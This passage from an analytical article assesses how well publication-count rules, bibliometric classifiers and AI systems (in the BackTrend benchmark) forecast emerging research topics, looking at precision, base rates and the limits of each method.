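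The rule was therefore about twice as precise as random choice. Flagging 71 topics at random would catch 9.6 surges on average. The rule caught 19, about four standard deviations more, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence may be somewhat weaker, because the study's popularity ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics. If the test did the same, it counted some surges twice.

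Accuracy, the fraction of all topics classified correctly, would be misleading here. The rule was right about 160 of 223 topics, or 72 percent, but a rule that never flagged anything would have been right about 87 percent. The critical success index avoids this problem by leaving out the topics that were correctly ignored:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

For the AI topics it is 19/82, or 23 percent. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) reports an accuracy of 69 percent and a CSI of 39 percent for forecasts made ten years after a term entered PubMed's official vocabulary.

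According to Klavans and colleagues, potential users of IARPA's FUSE programme helped set the minimum standard for a useful system. At least a third of the terms it flagged had to become prominent, and it had to flag at least half of all the terms that did. Just meeting both requirements gives a CSI of 25 percent, slightly above the early-warning rule's score. Klavans and colleagues' own forecasts passed this mark in six of nine fields. However, they set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of communities that later grew exceptionally, and no forecaster could know that number in advance.

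### False alarms and misses

The false alarms were mostly topics that grew quickly up to 2022 and then levelled off. Federated learning and causal inference peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts, contrastive learning at 2.1 times and offline reinforcement learning at 1.6 times. With a threshold of 2.4 instead of 3, the first two would have counted as successes.

The misses include interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold, both too old to meet the recency criterion. Whether these are real failures depends on the definition of emergence. The rule requires novelty but the definition of a surge doesn't, so an old topic that becomes popular again counts as a miss. Liang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by selecting for novelty separately from popularity.

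The test also left out the newest topics, such as retrieval-augmented generation and 3D Gaussian splatting, because they had fewer than ten papers in 2022. The recall of 63 percent therefore applies only to topics that had already reached that threshold.

### Whether the test was blind

The test was not fully blind, because some of the five successes that inspired the criteria, such as diffusion models, surged in the test years. The direct effect on the scores is probably small. 3D Gaussian splatting was not in the test, so at most four of the five cases could be among the 19 hits, assuming one label for each. Without those four, precision would be 22 percent, still almost double the base rate of 12 percent. The effect on the choice of criteria is harder to correct for. A rule modelled on topics that spread quickly across conferences will tend to find other topics of that kind, and the test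 years contained several.

### Predictions for 2026 to 2028

The rule flagged 126 topics in the 2025 data. If its precision stayed at 27 percent, about 34 of them would surge. Khanbayov and Kurban singled out the topics in the table below. The fourth column shows the count each topic would need to meet their definition of a surge.

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Three times 2025 | Prediction |
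|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and test-time compute (computing for longer before answering) | 47 | 216 | 648 | Dominant topic by 2026–2027, possibly 500 or more papers a year |
| Agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) | 12 | 51 | 153 | Surge in 2026–2027 |
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 201 | To be monitored in 2026–2028 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 291 | A top-ten topic by 2026 |
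| World models (which predict how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 | 120 | Surge in 2025–2026 |
| State space models (an alternative to transformers) | 11 | 42 | 126 | Surge likely by 2026–2027 if they work well in more settings |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its output) | 27 | 100 | 300 | Possibly 300–500 papers a year by 2027 |

Some of these predictions will be hard to score. Reasoning could reach the predicted 500 papers a year without tripling. The data also show no papers on reasoning in 2023 and 47 in 2024, although AI researchers had studied reasoning for decades, so part of the rise may come from how the software assigned labels. Because the predictions concern raw counts, growth of the conferences alone would make them more likely to come true.

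Published predictions like these are still unusual. Gracia found no commercial provider or public foresight programme that reports how its own past lists turned out. Gracia calls Khanbayov and Kurban's study the closest case to a sealed prediction that someone later judged. Klavans and colleagues named ten communities they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score the predictions once 2021 data were available, but Gracia could not find the results.

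### How the base rate changes the result

The early-warning rule works at AI conferences but may be nearly useless where surges are rarer. It flagged 63 percent of the topics that surged and 27 percent of those that didn't. If it did equally well on 1,000 PubMed topics, 14 of which would surge at Gracia's base rate of 1.4 percent, it would flag 9 of the 14 and 266 of the others. Its precision would then be about 3 percent.

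Gracia tested some simple methods on PubMed. He used each one to choose 20 topics a year from 2017 to 2022, then counted how many of the 120 choices surged and how many declined by at least 30 percent.

| Method | Surged | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Choosing the fastest-growing topics is the simplest way to turn an extrapolated count into a judgement of emergence. This method found 12 times as many surges as random choice, but more than twice as many of the topics it chose declined as surged. Burst detection, which looks for periods when papers arrive unusually fast, did much better.

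Gracia's own detector chose 85 topics that surged and three that declined. That is 47 times as many surges as random choice from all topics would have found. But the detector first narrows the topics to a pool of promising candidates, and random choice from that pool would have found 26.7 surges on average, so ranking the candidates improved the result 3.2-fold. The count also falls from 85 to 57 if a topic must reach 200 papers instead of 100 to qualify as a success.

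He already knew these outcomes when he developed the detector, and his company keeps its specification secret for commercial reasons, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Better evidence may come from six lists that he has sealed with timestamped digital fingerprints. He plans to judge five of them in early 2029 and the last in early 2030.

### The surge in language-model papers

The number of papers with the phrase "language model" rose from under 340 a year through 2022 to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, a rise that extrapolation could hardly have predicted. The count grew at least 11-fold in three years, or about 122 percent a year. If it had grown at that rate since 2017 and reached 340 in 2022, it would have started at about six papers.

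The change extended beyond language research. At ACL, the number of papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. CVPR, the computer vision conference, had no papers on them before 2020, yet they are now among its ten most common topics over the whole period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no forecasting model fitted to earlier counts could have allowed for its effects.

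Reinforcement learning was much easier to extrapolate. Its count rose every year, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, an average of 31 percent a year. But the conferences grew almost as fast, so its share of their papers rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent. A forecaster could have predicted this count well without learning anything about emergence.

*Deeper into innovation forecasting* argues that sudden growth is normal, and that most research fields at some point grow about a hundredfold within a year or so. It suggests that scientists moving in from neighbouring fields may be one cause. Klavans and colleagues describe such a migration after 2004, when researchers found a scalable way to make graphene and many who had worked on carbon nanotubes and related materials switched to it. An analyst could watch for authors new to a topic, but the surge has usually begun by the time they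 publish.

### Recognising a technology's stage from its curve

An analyst can also try to recognise a technology's current stage from the shape of its publication curve, without forecasting counts. Cauthen, Rai and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting technological maturity from bibliometric patterns*, trained a small neural network to tell emergence from growth. They calculated each technology's yearly share of the papers in Scopus, smoothed the curve and found its peak. They then labelled the years before the peak by a fixed rule. Emergence ends when the running total of the yearly values reaches about 20% of their sum up to the peak, and the remaining years are growth.

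For each year, the network received the first four derivatives of the curve, which describe its slope, how the slope is changing and so on. It returned the probability that the year belonged to the emergence stage. Cauthen and colleagues trained it on 22 technologies, including airbags and compact discs, and tested it on six others. Accuracy averaged 84.6 percent and ranged from 58.3 percent for directed energy to 94.4 percent for carbon nanotubes. After they trained a new network on 500 artificial curves, made by blending pairs of real ones, the average rose to 90.4 percent. Almost all the gain came from directed energy and confocal microscopy.

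Six technologies are too few to measure the accuracy precisely. The percentages count years, but neighbouring years on one smooth curve are nearly the same case, so the test has about six independent results. Their spread gives a 95 percent range of roughly 70 to 99 percent for the average. Part of the accuracy is also easy to achieve, since always answering "growth" would have been right 63 percent of the time in the artificial validation data.

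The choice of technologies limits the test more than its size does. Experts picked technologies they expected to have gone through a complete life cycle, and the labelling rule requires a peak. Every technology in the test had therefore already taken off, so the test can't measure how often the network would mistake a brief rise for lasting growth. The smoothing also used the complete curve, so the slope in a given year partly reflects papers from later years. The study shows that a network can often reproduce the labels for technologies that succeeded. To show that it can spot a take-off early, Cauthen and colleagues would need to cut each series off at the forecast origin and include technologies that faded.

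### Topics that have no name yet

A topic needs a name before anyone can count papers on it, and the name may come late. In July 2011, PubMed had eight papers on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, all under its code name, PSI-7977, so a search for "sofosbuvir" would have missed them. Gracia's detector dates the topic's rise to that month, more than two years before the drug's approval. He chose this famous case in hindsight and acknowledges that it does not show how often his method works.

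Official labels can take even longer. Gracia dates the start of spatial transcriptomics' rise to December 2018, but PubMed's official vocabulary added a heading for it only in January 2026. For four other topics the delay was 1 to 4.3 years, and for a sixth the heading came before the rise. New headings can also create false surges. One already had 1,411 papers attached to it on the day it appeared.

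In the BackTrend test, Zhou and colleagues gave AI systems the name of a mature topic, such as large language models, but not the names of its precursors. The systems had to list research directions from 2019 to 2023 that started small and later became important to the topic. Two AI researchers on the team confirmed 66 such directions across 18 of the 25 topics. For the other seven topics, no direction passed all the checks.

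The main score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The best system, DeepSeek-R1, reached 10.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 reached 5.7 percent. These scores understate how well the systems did, because each system had to list at least ten directions for every topic and type of direction, while the reference lists average 2.2. If a system made ten predictions and exactly one matched each reference direction, it would average an F1 of about 33 percent. Human reviewers also judged about half of a sample of unmatched predictions plausible.

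Coverage is a fairer measure, since it doesn't penalise extra predictions. The best system's ten most confident predictions covered 18.5 percent of the confirmed directions. All seven systems were better at recovering research problems than new methods, which is discouraging for technology forecasting. More searching didn't reliably help. One agent's F1 rose from 4.9 percent without searches to 7.9 percent with eight rounds, then fell to 5.6 percent with no limit.

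Real forecasting is harder than this test, because the systems already had information about which topics had become important. Some may also have been trained on later papers, although they were instructed to use only earlier evidence. BackTrend doesn't test count models, but its results suggest that AI systems can't yet reliably list the young topics that a count model would need.

### From papers to working technology

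Even a correctly predicted surge in papers doesn't mean a technology works or that anyone will use it. Cauthen and colleagues included optical computers among their training technologies because papers on them rose, peaked and declined, but optical computers never replaced electronic ones. Papers on the smallpox vaccine peaked twice, first during the eradication campaign of the 1970s and again between 1998 and 2010, when researchers worried about bioterrorism. The later papers were mostly about how best to vaccinate a population, not about making or improving the vaccine.

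Gracia looked for a link between early growth in the literature and success in 125 drugs, of which 109 survived and 16 failed. When a surviving drug was compared with a failed one, the survivor had stronger early growth 49.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. With only 16 failures, the 95 percent range runs from 35 to 65 percent, so the data allow for a modest link but not a strong one.

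Other evidence measures progress more directly. NASA's technology readiness levels, for example, rate a technology by what its developers have demonstrated, from basic principles to use in real missions. Collecting such evidence takes experts and time, so proponents of publication counts usually defend them as meant only for screening. Khanbayov and Kurban call their rule a screening heuristic, and FUSE aimed to alert analysts to areas worth exploring further. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses forecasts of extreme growth to choose research areas for analysis.

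Even modest precision can be useful for screening. An expert who reviewed all 223 AI topics would have read about 7.4 topics per surge, compared with 3.7 for an expert who reviewed only the 71 flagged topics. At PubMed's lower base rate, the same rule would reduce the reading from about 71 topics per surge to 31. The expert can then check each flagged topic for working prototypes, falling costs, successful trials or paying customers.

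Experts who review the flagged topics can remove false alarms, but they don't see the surges that the screen missed. The screening rule should therefore flag more topics than the analyst expects to keep. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged topics would also show roughly how many surges the rule misses.
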